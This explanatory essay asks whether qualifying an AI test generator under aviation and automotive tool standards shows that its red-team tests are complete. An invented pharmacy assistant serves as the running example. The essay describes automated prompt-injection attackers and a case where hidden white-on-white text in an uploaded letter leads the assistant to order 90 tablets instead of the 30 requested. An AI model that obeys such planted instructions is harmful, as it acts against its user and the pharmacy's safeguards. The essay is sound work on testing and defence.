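# Tool qualification and the completeness of AI red-teaming and test generation

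## Two questions about an AI system that writes tests

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking how it behaves. Engineers traditionally wrote a program's collection of tests, called its test suite, by hand or with tools that did narrow, predictable parts of the work. Language models can now write whole suites, thousands of tests at a time. When the program under test is an AI system, the models can also attack it, trying one approach after another until it misbehaves.

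Industries that certify software already use a process called tool qualification to decide when engineers can trust a software tool's output without a separate check. DO-178C is the guidance that the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE publish for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion document on qualifying tools. ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.

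Under DO-330, qualification rests on the tool operational requirements, a document that states what the tool must do for its user. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program checker of that name, lists this document first among the things the checker would need before an aviation project could rely on its results without verifying them independently.

An AI system that writes tests raises two questions. The first is whether it meets the requirements its users set. The second is whether those requirements are complete enough that a tool meeting all of them would produce tests that reach everything that can go wrong. Tool qualification addresses the first question, with more rigour when a tool error could cause more harm. Aviation addresses the second with separate measurements, chiefly structural coverage, which is the share of a program's code structure that its requirements-based tests exercise.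 AI red-teaming has no agreed equivalent of these measurements.

### Tests, oracles and red-team campaigns

A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is the rule, program or judge that decides whether the test passed. In *Coverage and Its Discontents*, Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) observe that building an oracle can be trivial, as when the only failure of interest is a crash, or profoundly difficult, as when the program must be correct in every respect. Building one for a chatbot is close to the difficult extreme because there is seldom one right answer to compare with. The oracle is therefore usually a person or a second AI model with a scoring rubric, and either can misjudge a harmful answer.

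A red-team campaign is a bounded effort, by people or AI systems, to make a system behave harmfully. The term comes from US military planning in the 1960s, when the "red team" was the side that played the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the British online-safety regulator Ofcom, divides a typical campaign into four steps. The organisers pick a team and set objectives, the team writes attack prompts and enters them, someone analyses the outputs, and the developer acts on the findings. Unlike a benchmark, which gives every model the same prompts, a red team can change its prompts as it learns where the system is weak.

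There is little agreement beyond that outline. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) object that this definition doesn't specify which flaws testers should look for or how to judge whether they looked well. They reviewed six red-teaming exercises and the research literature, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success.

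The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack produces the harmful behaviour. The choice of denominator matters. An attacker who tries fifty times in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each has a success rate of 2% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) gives both kinds of figure for a model that writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, web page or file in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. OpenAI trained the model against a population of defender models, rewarding GPT-Red for each valid failure it provoked and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. In a replica of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's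 attacks in training GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Because the 84% is a share of scenarios rather than attacks, comparing it with the 0.05% does not measure how much the models improved.

Petri, an open-source tool, does a broader job. An "auditor" model simulates a situation and converses with the model under test, and a "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It updated the tool to its third version in May 2026 and handed its development to the non-profit Meridian Labs. People still choose what the auditor tests for by supplying short "seed" instructions, from which it builds its scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 ready-made seeds.

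### A pharmacy assistant and 1,000 test conversations

An invented case makes the two questions easier to hold apart. A pharmacy chain runs an AI assistant that answers dosage questions and places refill orders. Before launch its developers write down ten hazards, a hazard being a way the system could cause harm. Seven concern answers:

- stating a dose above the safe maximum
- giving an adult dose for a child
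- missing a dangerous interaction between two medicines
- overlooking an allergy on the patient's record
- confusing two medicines with similar names
- advising a patient to stop abruptly a medicine that needs tapering
- failing to send a suspected overdose to emergency care

The other three concern orders: refilling an expired prescription, refilling a controlled drug too early, and ordering for the wrong patient.

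The developers instruct an AI generator to write 1,000 test conversations, 100 for each hazard. Every conversation must include a patient, a medicine and a request that would trigger the hazard in a faulty assistant. A judge model grades each transcript pass or fail against a rubric.

Checking that the generator followed its instructions is tedious but possible. The developers can count the conversations, run the generator again to see whether it behaves consistently, and ask a pharmacist to read a sample and confirm that the medicines exist and the requests concern the right hazards. Suppose all these checks pass.

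A customer has prescriptions for the same medicine under its brand name and its generic name, and asks for refills of both. The assistant orders both, and the customer takes a double dose. None of the ten entries describes duplicate supply. The generator has no defect that a qualification exercise would find, and it could write another 10,000 conversations to the same specification without testing for this.

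The hazard space is all the ways a system could cause harm in use, and the hazard list is the part of that space that someone has written down. Red-teamers usually aim to cover the whole space, but they can only give a test generator a list. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes red-teamers' main objective as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface".

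Tests can also cover a listed hazard too narrowly. All 100 conversations about drug interactions might pair warfarin with aspirin, in polite English, with both drugs named in the opening message. That hazard would have its full number of tests, but most dangerous combinations would remain untried. Human red-teaming can become narrow too. In their earlier review, Feffer and colleagues describe red-teamers on a time limit who kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there.

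In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed and rewrote five real sets of red-team instructions to name harm to autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. They then aimed 22,500 attacks at five open-weight models. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. These estimates are rough because the study covered only three kinds of harm and five targets.

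A capable generator might detect the missing hazard by itself, and OpenAI's account offers some encouragement. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, which planted fake reasoning in the target's input and succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. But people had specified, for each training environment, what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success. It found a new route to a harm already on the list, which is different from recognising that a pharmacy's list should include duplicate refills. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that an optimiser confined to a fixed set of harms cannot detect what the set leaves out. Gaikwad says the argument would be refuted if an automated attacker, working from an English-centred list, surfaced harms specific to other settings as often as evaluators native to those settings do.

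### When nothing fails

A clean result is a test suite or campaign that ends with no failures found. If the pharmacy assistant passes all 1,000 conversations, its developers have a clean result and would like to take it as a good sign about the assistant. Groce and his co-authors write that software test suites in general are hardest to assess once they stop finding bugs, because either the program is mostly correct or the suite is too weak. The pharmacy assistant could pass every conversation despite a flaw because the list lacks a hazard, the conversations are too mild or too alike to trigger the flaw, or the judge model passed a dangerous answer.

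In Gaikwad's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, received 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and a classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. It labelled none of the English responses unsafe. When the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it labelled 35 of the 375 responses unsafe. Translation and classifier errors may account for some of the 35, since no native speaker checked the labels, and one small model is limited evidence. But a tester who ran only the English prompts would have correctly reported no unsafe responses and missed that the model was less safe for many of its likely users. A pharmacy that serves Tagalog-speaking customers but tests only in English could miss the same problem.

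GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of one in 2,000 is low, but the test used GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had also used to train the model. The figure is good evidence that the model resists the kinds of attack GPT-Red writes, and weaker evidence that it resists other kinds. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

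### The dispute over clean results

Results like these usually go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The pharmacy's safety case might cite the generator's qualification, the 1,000 passes, a pharmacist's review and a rule that a human approves every order. The fact that a qualified generator found no failures does not by itself show that the assistant is safe.

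The thesis is that this inference fails because qualification shows that a tool meets its written requirements, not that the tests it produces reach every hazard. A clean result should therefore count as evidence of safety only when it comes with a separate measure of coverage. Feffer et al. agree, concluding after their experiment with instructions that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

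*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for AI agents, says that coverage and attack success rate can give conflicting results, so an evaluation has to account for both. Gaikwad wants every benchmark to list the languages, jurisdictions and settings it leaves out.

The strongest objection is statistical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that critics have gone too far in dismissing clean results, and that the value of these results can be calculated. Suppose the question is whether a model produces a certain harm on 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A clean run of 520 prompts then provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure would, because a harm as common as 1% should have appeared. For rare harms, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean run, and a clean run of any practical size provides almost no evidence. On this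 view, a rule that disregarded every clean result without a coverage figure would discard useful information. Kaur's argument has conditions, including that the test inputs represent what the system will meet in use, and a defender of the thesis can reply that coverage is needed to show this.

Research on ordinary code is also divided, Groce and colleagues found, on whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults than other suites of the same size. Coverage of hazards is harder to measure because it requires a total to measure against. Engineers can count the lines and branches of a program, but the pharmacy's total comes from a list of ten hazards that its own developers wrote. A suite can cover all ten without testing a customer who has one medicine under two names.

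## What tool qualification establishes

Under DO-178C, a project qualifies a software tool to obtain "certification credit" for its use on a specific airborne system. Credit means that the certification authority accepts the tool's output as evidence for one of the objectives in DO-178C. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, lists 71 objectives for software at the most critical level, so projects have good reason to automate. The credit doesn't transfer from one aircraft system to another. Vendors sell packages of test cases and documents that reduce the work, but each project still has to show that the package fits its own use of the tool.

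### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification when a project uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a DO-178C process and nobody verifies the output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) discusses these cases. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers explain the guidance but are not part of it.

A tool needs no qualification if the project doesn't use it to meet an objective. A tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software also needs none, as long as someone verifies its output independently. Projects typically leave their compilers unqualified because they test the compiled program anyway.

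A test generator can't put an error into the software, but it can fail to reveal one. It also doesn't need to be qualified if someone verifies its output, but that verification has to confirm the activity the tool took over. If the pharmacy chain's generator took over only the writing of conversations, a pharmacist who reads all 1,000 has confirmed the writing. If it also took over the choice of what to test, reading the conversations would reveal little about what is missing, and the pharmacist would have to make that choice again from scratch.

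Using a second AI model as the checker would be cheaper, but it may not remove the need for qualification. In *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, a talk comparing the rules of several industries, Lawford notes that on a literal reading of DO-330 and ISO 26262, two tools that check each other's answers seem to need no qualification. Cofer considers the same arrangement and concludes that the tools probably do need to be qualified.

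DO-330 also discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) reports that the main concern was whether the qualified tool could meet every objective that applies to the other tool's output. Pothon also lists the risk that a single error affects both tools, which separate development teams or dissimilar techniques can reduce. Two language models working from the pharmacy's ten hazards would both omit duplicate refills, even if different companies had built them.

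### Criteria and levels

Section 12.2 of DO-178C sorts tools by what their errors could do:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could fail to detect an error, where the project also uses the output to justify dropping or reducing some other process. That can be another verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
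- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error, where the project makes no such further claim.

The criterion and the software level determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5. The software level depends on how severe a failure would be, from catastrophic at level A through hazardous at B and major at C to minor at D.

| | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
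| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14. The forum's example of a TQL-1 tool turns diagrams into source code for level A software, and nobody then reviews the code against the diagrams. Most tools are TQL-5, and qualifying one requires no evidence about how its makers developed it, which the forum calls a "full black box approach".

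Lawford divides the 14 objectives into six on the tool's operational requirements and installation, four on liaison with the certifier, two on quality assurance, and two on configuration management, which keeps track of the version in use. TQL-4 adds another 24, mostly because the developer has to derive detailed tool requirements from the operational ones.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the project claims for it. Lawford gives the example of a team that formally proves that its code conforms to its detailed requirements and then skips unit testing. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the example of a team that tests a model of the software instead of verifying the code that a qualified generator produced from the model. Pothon explains that criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C relies on several verification "filters" to catch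 errors. A project that uses one tool's results to drop another check has removed a filter, so it needs more confidence in the tool.

### From operational requirements to tests of the tool

Qualification starts when the user writes the operational requirements, which only need to cover the functions the project relies on. At TQL-1 to TQL-4, the developer then refines these into tool requirements, which must describe every function of the tool, and builds and tests the tool against them. At TQL-5, the project can skip this stage.

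The user then installs the tool where the project will run it, writes test cases with expected results for each operational requirement, and records whether the tool complied. For a tool that enforces a coding rule, the cases might be one short program that breaks the rule and another that obeys it, and the tool should flag only the first.

So far this is verification, which compares the tool with its requirements. DO-330 adds two validation objectives, numbers 6 and 7 in its table T-0. Under objective 6, reviewers check that the operational requirements are complete and relevant for the credit claimed. Under objective 7, the user runs the tool in its working environment to see whether it meets all the needs of the process, including unwritten ones, as Pothon explains. Both objectives apply even at TQL-5.

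Qualifying a code generator gives confidence, in Pothon's summary, that "what is in the model is in the code", but it gives no confidence in the model itself. If the engineers forgot to include a function in the model, even a perfect generator will leave it out of the code.

Developers of tools above TQL-5 sometimes also have to measure structural coverage of the tool's own code. The developer of a test generator could report 100% coverage, and that figure would not depend on the list of hazards a user later gave the tool.

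### An AI test generator under DO-330

Pothon's examples of criterion 3 include a tool similar to the pharmacy's generator. It turns test cases into test procedures, the scripts for running them. A project can claim credit from it for one objective, that the test procedures are correct. DO-178C has separate objectives for whether the tests cover the requirements and the code.

Cofer also treats these matters separately when giving examples of what an applicant tells the certification authority. One example is why the applicant thinks the tool is acceptable, and another is "why we think these 1000 tests are sufficient". The test results come last, "almost incidentally".

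An AI test generator used like this would be a criterion 3 tool, so it would be TQL-5 at every software level. It would move to criterion 2 if its results replaced other checks. Suppose the pharmacy chain had planned for two pharmacists to spend a week trying to make the assistant fail, but cancels the exercise because all 1,000 generated conversations passed. The generator hasn't changed, but the chain now relies on it to find whatever the pharmacists would have found. For software at level A or B, that would raise the generator to TQL-4. These levels are specific to aviation, but other industries can use DO-330 if they define their own criteria and levels.

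The black-box approach at TQL-5 suits a language model quite well because nobody has to explain how the model works internally. TQL-4 would be much harder because the tool requirements would have to describe all the tool's functionality, and it's difficult to see how anyone could do that for a general-purpose model.

Pothon describes two options for a project that can't reach TQL-4 directly. The project can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the wider credit. Or it can start at TQL-5, keep a service history, and propose dropping another verification activity if the records show that the activity never found an error. The second option is suspect in red-teaming, because human testers who found nothing after the generator had run may have had nothing to find or may have been working from the same list as the generator.

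Even TQL-5 qualification would not be straightforward. *ESBMC* points out that certification frameworks assume a tool gives the same output for the same input, which language models don't reliably do. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change the output even if a project fixes the model's version and sets its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) adds that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL don't yet have formal criteria for accepting certification evidence generated by machine learning.

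One possible way around this is to qualify a simpler program that checks the generator's output, instead of the generator itself. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a Rockwell Collins study that explored this idea for model checkers, which search a system's possible states for violations of a property. The model checker produces a proof certificate for its answer, and a separate program checks the certificate. That separate program is the one that would be qualified.

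This works because the certificate contains what the checker needs to confirm the claim. A test suite contains no comparable proof that it is complete. A checker for the pharmacy's conversations could confirm their number, format and labels, but it would need a definition of a complete suite to confirm that they form one.

### ISO 26262 and tool malfunctions

The clause on tools in ISO 26262 (Part 8, clause 11) applies when safety work relies on a tool working correctly and nobody examines the relevant outputs. The user makes two ratings, and Lawford quotes the definition of each.

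Tool impact is rated TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is the degree of confidence that the team would prevent or detect a malfunction and its erroneous output. It is rated TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less.

A tool's impact (TI) and error-detection ratings together determine its tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, matching its error-detection rating. TCL1 tools need no qualification. *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a white paper by the test-tool vendor LDRA, classifies the company's own products as TI2 because they can miss errors, and says TCL2 is generally the best they can realistically achieve.

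Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 have four possible qualification methods:

- increased confidence from earlier use
- evaluation of the tool's development process
- validation of the tool
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard

The choice depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a rating from A to D based on how severe a hazardous event would be, how exposed people are to it and how controllable it is. For TCL2 tools, the standard highly recommends the first two methods up to ASIL C and the last two at ASIL D. Validation is the closest to DO-330's approach, because the user runs the tool on test cases with known answers. All four methods concern the tool's reliability, and none measures which hazards the tool's tests leave out.

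A BMW project shows how to handle the two matters separately. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) checked the logic that switches a self-driving car to a backup when a component fails. They used NuSMV, an open-source model checker, and qualified it by validation. The dangerous malfunction was a missed violation, so they deliberately put failures into the model to see whether the tool would detect them. They write that the aim was to prove the tool's accuracy and that a subset of test cases was enough for this.

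They addressed the completeness of the analysis in other ways. Experts reviewed the formal specifications to ensure they were complete. The team also built a matrix of 48 possible failures and checked every single failure and all 2,256 ordered pairs (48 × 47). They could count the total because they had limited the combinations to those within the scope of ISO 26262. They found one case that nobody had specified, in which unlucky timing during the recovery of a communication bus activated two operating modes at once.

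Clause 11 is harder to apply when a test suite has a gap. A generator malfunctions if it writes 97 conversations instead of 100 or invents a medicine. But if it writes all 1,000 conversations to specification from a list that lacks duplicate refills, it has worked correctly, so on the natural reading of the clause the team has no malfunction to detect.

If the pharmacy's developers defined the generator's job more strictly, as finding whatever could go wrong with the assistant, every missed hazard would be a malfunction. To claim TD1 or TD2, they would then need reason to think they would notice an omission, which they could do only by comparing the suite with something more complete. Without that comparison, the generator is TD3 and therefore TCL3. Validating the generator would require the same comparison.

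The automotive industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. A car can do exactly what its designers specified and still be dangerous. Similarly, a test generation tool can work correctly and still produce an incomplete test suite. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO 26262 as fault-oriented and a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, as extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements.

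### Three requirements for the pharmacy's generator

Suppose the pharmacy chain decides to qualify its generator along the lines of TQL-5. The developers write three operational requirements:

1. For each hazard on the list supplied, the generator shall produce 100 conversations labelled with that hazard.
2. Each conversation shall contain a patient, a medicine from the pharmacy's catalogue and a typed request that would trigger the labelled hazard in a faulty assistant.
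3. No two conversations for the same hazard shall have the same patient, medicine and request.

The developers can test all three requirements. A script checks the counts, looks up every medicine in the catalogue, searches for repeats and finds no errors. Testing whether the conversations trigger the hazard takes more work. The developers make ten faulty copies of the assistant, each with one safeguard removed, and run the matching conversations against each copy. The copy that no longer checks refill dates reorders a controlled drug too early in all 100 of its conversations, and the other nine copies also fail in all of theirs. The developers repeat the exercise with two other hazard lists to check that the first result wasn't luck. They now have good evidence that the generator meets its requirements.

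The assistant also lets customers upload documents, such as a letter from a hospital, and reads them before it places an order. A customer who wants more tablets than the doctor prescribed adds an instruction to a letter, in white text on a white background, to order 90 tablets. The customer types a request for the usual 30, but the assistant orders 90. This is a prompt injection, the kind of attack that OpenAI trained GPT-Red to write.

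None of the 1,000 conversations tests for hidden instructions. The hazard list has no entry for them, and the second requirement describes conversations made up of typed requests, with no attachments.

A more inventive generator might produce a conversation with a doctored letter, but it would have no valid label for that conversation, and the developers' script would report an error. The developers could allow such conversations as a function outside the operational requirements. Qualification would then give them no credit for that function, because they would not have shown how reliably the generator performs it.

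### Writing completeness into the requirements

A certification engineer might reply that these are bad requirements and that a proper qualification would have rejected them. Under paragraph 6.2.2.b of DO-330, the operational requirements should demonstrate coverage of the process that the tool will eliminate, reduce or automate. *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2018) explains that this calls for reviews and analyses to ensure that the requirements are "sufficient and correct" for that purpose. If the generator is replacing the chain's safety testing, requirements that ignore uploads are insufficient, so on this argument an incomplete suite is a failure of qualification.

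The engineer is right about the rule, and the thesis needs adjusting. If the chain's testers used to try uploaded letters, a competent reviewer would notice that the requirements don't mention them. Objective 7 would give the developers another chance to notice the omission when they ran the generator.

But 6.2.2.b compares the tool with the process it replaces. Cofer likewise describes the purpose of qualification as providing confidence at least equivalent to that of the replaced process. If the testers had always written their conversations by hand from the same ten hazards, the generator would fully cover their process even though nobody had ever tested an upload. For a new kind of AI system there may be no earlier process, which leaves the reviewer with little to compare.

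The developers could instead make completeness a separate requirement, but it would be hard to word. "The generator shall test every hazard" isn't verifiable, because a single missed hazard would show that the generator had failed, but no test could show that it had missed none. Objective 4 in table T-0 is that operational requirements are "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent", and the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) confirms that reviewers should check verifiability along with the rest. Lawford's breakdown of the TQL-5 objectives doesn't include objective 4, so at that level reviewers would have to catch the problem in the review for sufficiency. A requirement to test every hazard on the list would be verifiable, but the developers already have that requirement.

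Comparing the generator with people is more promising, and DO-330 has a precedent for it. Pothon explains that a project can qualify an emulator, a program that stands in for the aircraft's computer during testing, by running a representative set of tests on both and comparing the results. The pharmacy chain could similarly give the assistant to a panel of pharmacists and security testers for two weeks. If the panel found 14 hazards, including the doctored letter, the generator would have to reach all 14.

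OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human red-teamers was a little like this, although people had already chosen the scenarios. The chain would be much better off with the panel's findings than with its original list. But it would be defining completeness as whatever this panel found in two weeks, so a fifteenth hazard that the panel missed would stay untested.

The developers could also define completeness with a grid. Ten hazards, three input channels (typing, speech and uploaded documents) and six languages make 180 combinations. A requirement for five conversations in each combination, 900 in all, is easy to verify. Sixty of the combinations would involve uploads, but ordinary letters that mention an allergy could meet the requirement for one of these, and hidden instructions would go untested unless someone had made hostile documents a separate category.

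With either the panel or the grid, someone has to decide what counts as complete before anyone can qualify the generator against that standard. DO-330 provides for a review of that decision but does not define completeness for a chatbot's hazards. *ESBMC* describes how, when language models write formal specifications for a program checker, an incomplete specification can lead to a result that is technically valid but gives false assurance.

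Qualification is more useful once the developers have a definition they can justify. They could then rely on the generator to fill all 180 combinations each time they updated the assistant, without rechecking every conversation. People who understand pharmacies and prompt injection would still need to judge whether those are the right 180 combinations.

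## How aviation checks that tests are complete

DO-178C calls for two measurements of how complete an aviation project's tests are. One compares the tests with the software's requirements, and the other compares them with its code. Both apply whether a person or a tool wrote the tests, and a project gets no credit for completeness by qualifying its test generator.

### Requirements first, then code

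An aviation software project has two levels of software requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements describe the design in enough detail for a programmer to write code from it. Engineers write tests from both. Some tests use normal inputs, and others, called robustness tests, use abnormal ones, such as a sensor reading outside its range. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that DO-178C clarified that robustness tests must also come from requirements.

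Engineers next analyze requirements coverage, the share of written requirements that have adequate tests. They check that every requirement has tests and that these include both normal and robustness cases.

The next step is structural coverage analysis. Engineers usually add small probes to a copy of the program, run the same tests on it, and record which parts of the code ran. If some parts did not run, they have to find out why. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) stress that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. The tutorial, written for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the previous edition, DO-178B, but DO-178C kept the coverage objectives it explains.

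Table A-7 of DO-178C lists the testing objectives. The first two concern whether the test procedures and results are correct, and the other seven concern coverage:

| Objective | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Tests cover the high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Tests cover the low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Tests achieve MC/DC | Yes | No | No | No |
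| 6. Tests achieve decision coverage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Tests achieve statement coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. Tests exercise the coupling between components | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9. Engineers verify code that they cannot trace to the source | Yes | No | No | No |

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest of the three code measures. Objective 8 concerns the data that components pass to each other and how one component controls another.

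Objective 9 is new in DO-178C's table, but the underlying rule is older. It applies when a compiler or another build tool adds machine code that doesn't correspond directly to anything the programmer wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that, in some programs, tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the machine code.

A project needs the second measurement because a test suite can cover every requirement and still leave code untested. Programmers make choices that the requirements don't specify. In an example from the tutorial, the requirement is to monitor a stop light. One programmer's code reads the red lamp directly, while another's infers red whenever green and yellow are both off. The two versions agree as long as exactly one lamp is lit, but in a power failure only the second reports a red light. A tester who works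 from the requirement may not know which version the programmer chose.

RTCA and EUROCAE give their official reason for structural coverage analysis in FAQ 43 of DO-248, a companion document to the guidance. Hayhurst and colleagues reprint the answer. Requirements-based tests and requirements coverage analysis provide evidence that the intended functions work. They can't provide complete evidence that there are no unintended functions, because code that no requirement calls for may never run during the tests. RTCA and EUROCAE wanted further evidence, and they chose structural coverage analysis for DO-178B because it was technically feasible.

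If the tests show that every intended function works, and the analysis shows that the tests reached all the code, an unintended function is less likely to go undetected. The drafters claim only "a greater level of confidence" for this combination. They count code as exercised only if the test compared its behaviour with the matching requirement, so a suite that ran the whole program without checking any results would not qualify.

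### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

The pharmacy assistant contains ordinary code as well as a language model, and that code can illustrate the three measures. Suppose a short program holds an order for a pharmacist if the medicine is a controlled drug (A) or the patient is a child (B). A and B are conditions, which are true-or-false expressions with no "and", "or" or "not". The whole expression, A or B, is a decision.

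- **Statement coverage** means that every statement in the program runs at least once.
- **Decision coverage** means that every decision comes out both true and false, and that the tests use every point of entry and exit in the program.
- **MC/DC** adds that every condition takes both values and that each condition affects its decision's outcome on its own.

Statement coverage is a weak check, as an example from Hayhurst and colleagues shows. Their program divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0, and then adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement, but it would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first condition.

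For the decision (A or B), three tests are enough to achieve MC/DC. The letters in each test's name give the values of A and B:

| Test | A: controlled drug | B: child | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF | True | False | Hold |
| FT | False | True | Hold |
| FF | False | False | Release |

TF and FF alone achieve decision coverage, because the program holds one order and releases the other. But neither order is for a child, so both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten B. The program would then release children's orders without a pharmacist's check.

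Adding FT fixes this. Comparing TF with FF shows the effect of A, since only A has changed, and comparing FT with FF shows the effect of B. The fourth combination, TT, isn't needed, because when both conditions are true, changing just one doesn't change the result.

Testing every combination of n separate conditions in a decision takes 2^n tests, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1. With two conditions, that saves only one test. With six, MC/DC needs 7 tests instead of 64, as LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025) illustrates. With 36, it needs 37 instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years to run at 100 tests a second.

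Decisions that long are rare. The tutorial includes a count of the logical expressions in level A software from five pieces of aircraft equipment. Of the 20,256 expressions, two had 36 or more conditions and 81% had only one, in which case MC/DC is the same as decision coverage.

DO-178B required engineers to show a condition's independent effect by changing that condition while holding all the others fixed. This is impossible for a decision such as (A and B) or (A and C), because A appears twice and each appearance counts as a separate condition. Pothon explains that DO-178C officially permits an alternative called masking MC/DC, in which other conditions may change too, provided the logic of the decision shows that they didn't cause the change in the outcome.

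Even tests that achieve full MC/DC can miss a mistake in the decision being measured. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, gives an example with misplaced brackets. In a pharmacy version of that example, the program should release an order if the prescription is in date (A) and either a pharmacist has approved the order (B) or it is a routine repeat (C). That is A and (B or C), but the programmer writes (A and B) or C.

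The tests TTF, TFF, TFT and FTF achieve MC/DC for both versions, and both versions give the same four results. No test covers a routine repeat on an expired prescription without approval (FFT), which the faulty program would release. The pharmacy's hazard list includes refilling an expired prescription, but a reviewer could easily think the tests had covered that hazard because FTF uses an expired prescription.

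### Why tests written from the code don't count

When tests haven't run a branch of the code, the quickest way to cover it is to read the code, find inputs that reach the branch, and record whatever the program does as the expected result. This is called structural testing. DO-178A, an earlier edition of the guidance, required it, but under DO-178B and DO-178C it doesn't count toward the coverage objectives.

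FAQ 44, which Hayhurst and colleagues also reprint, describes two problems with writing tests from the code. Such tests can't reveal that a programmer failed to implement a requirement, because there is no code for that requirement to base a test on. Testers also tend to treat the program's actual output as correct, so they may miss even simple coding errors.

The resulting figure can be very misleading. Suppose the programmer of the order-holding program forgot that children's orders need a check. The code then contains only one condition, whether the medicine is a controlled drug. A tester who reads the code writes one test with a controlled drug and one without. Both tests pass, and together they achieve 100% statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. A tester who started from the requirement would have written a test with a child's order, and it would have failed.

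DO-178C made the rule more explicit. According to Pothon, paragraph 6.4.4.1.d now says that only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage. The committee also moved a note about the number of test cases out of the main text, because readers could take it as permission to design tests around the code.

Engineers can still use a coverage report to see where a test is missing, but they have to return to the requirements to write it. Hayhurst and colleagues show how a test written this way can expose an error that the existing tests missed. In their example, a program should calculate A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer types B instead of A. Four tests that reviewers had accepted as adequate all pass because the wrong formula happens to give the right answer each time.

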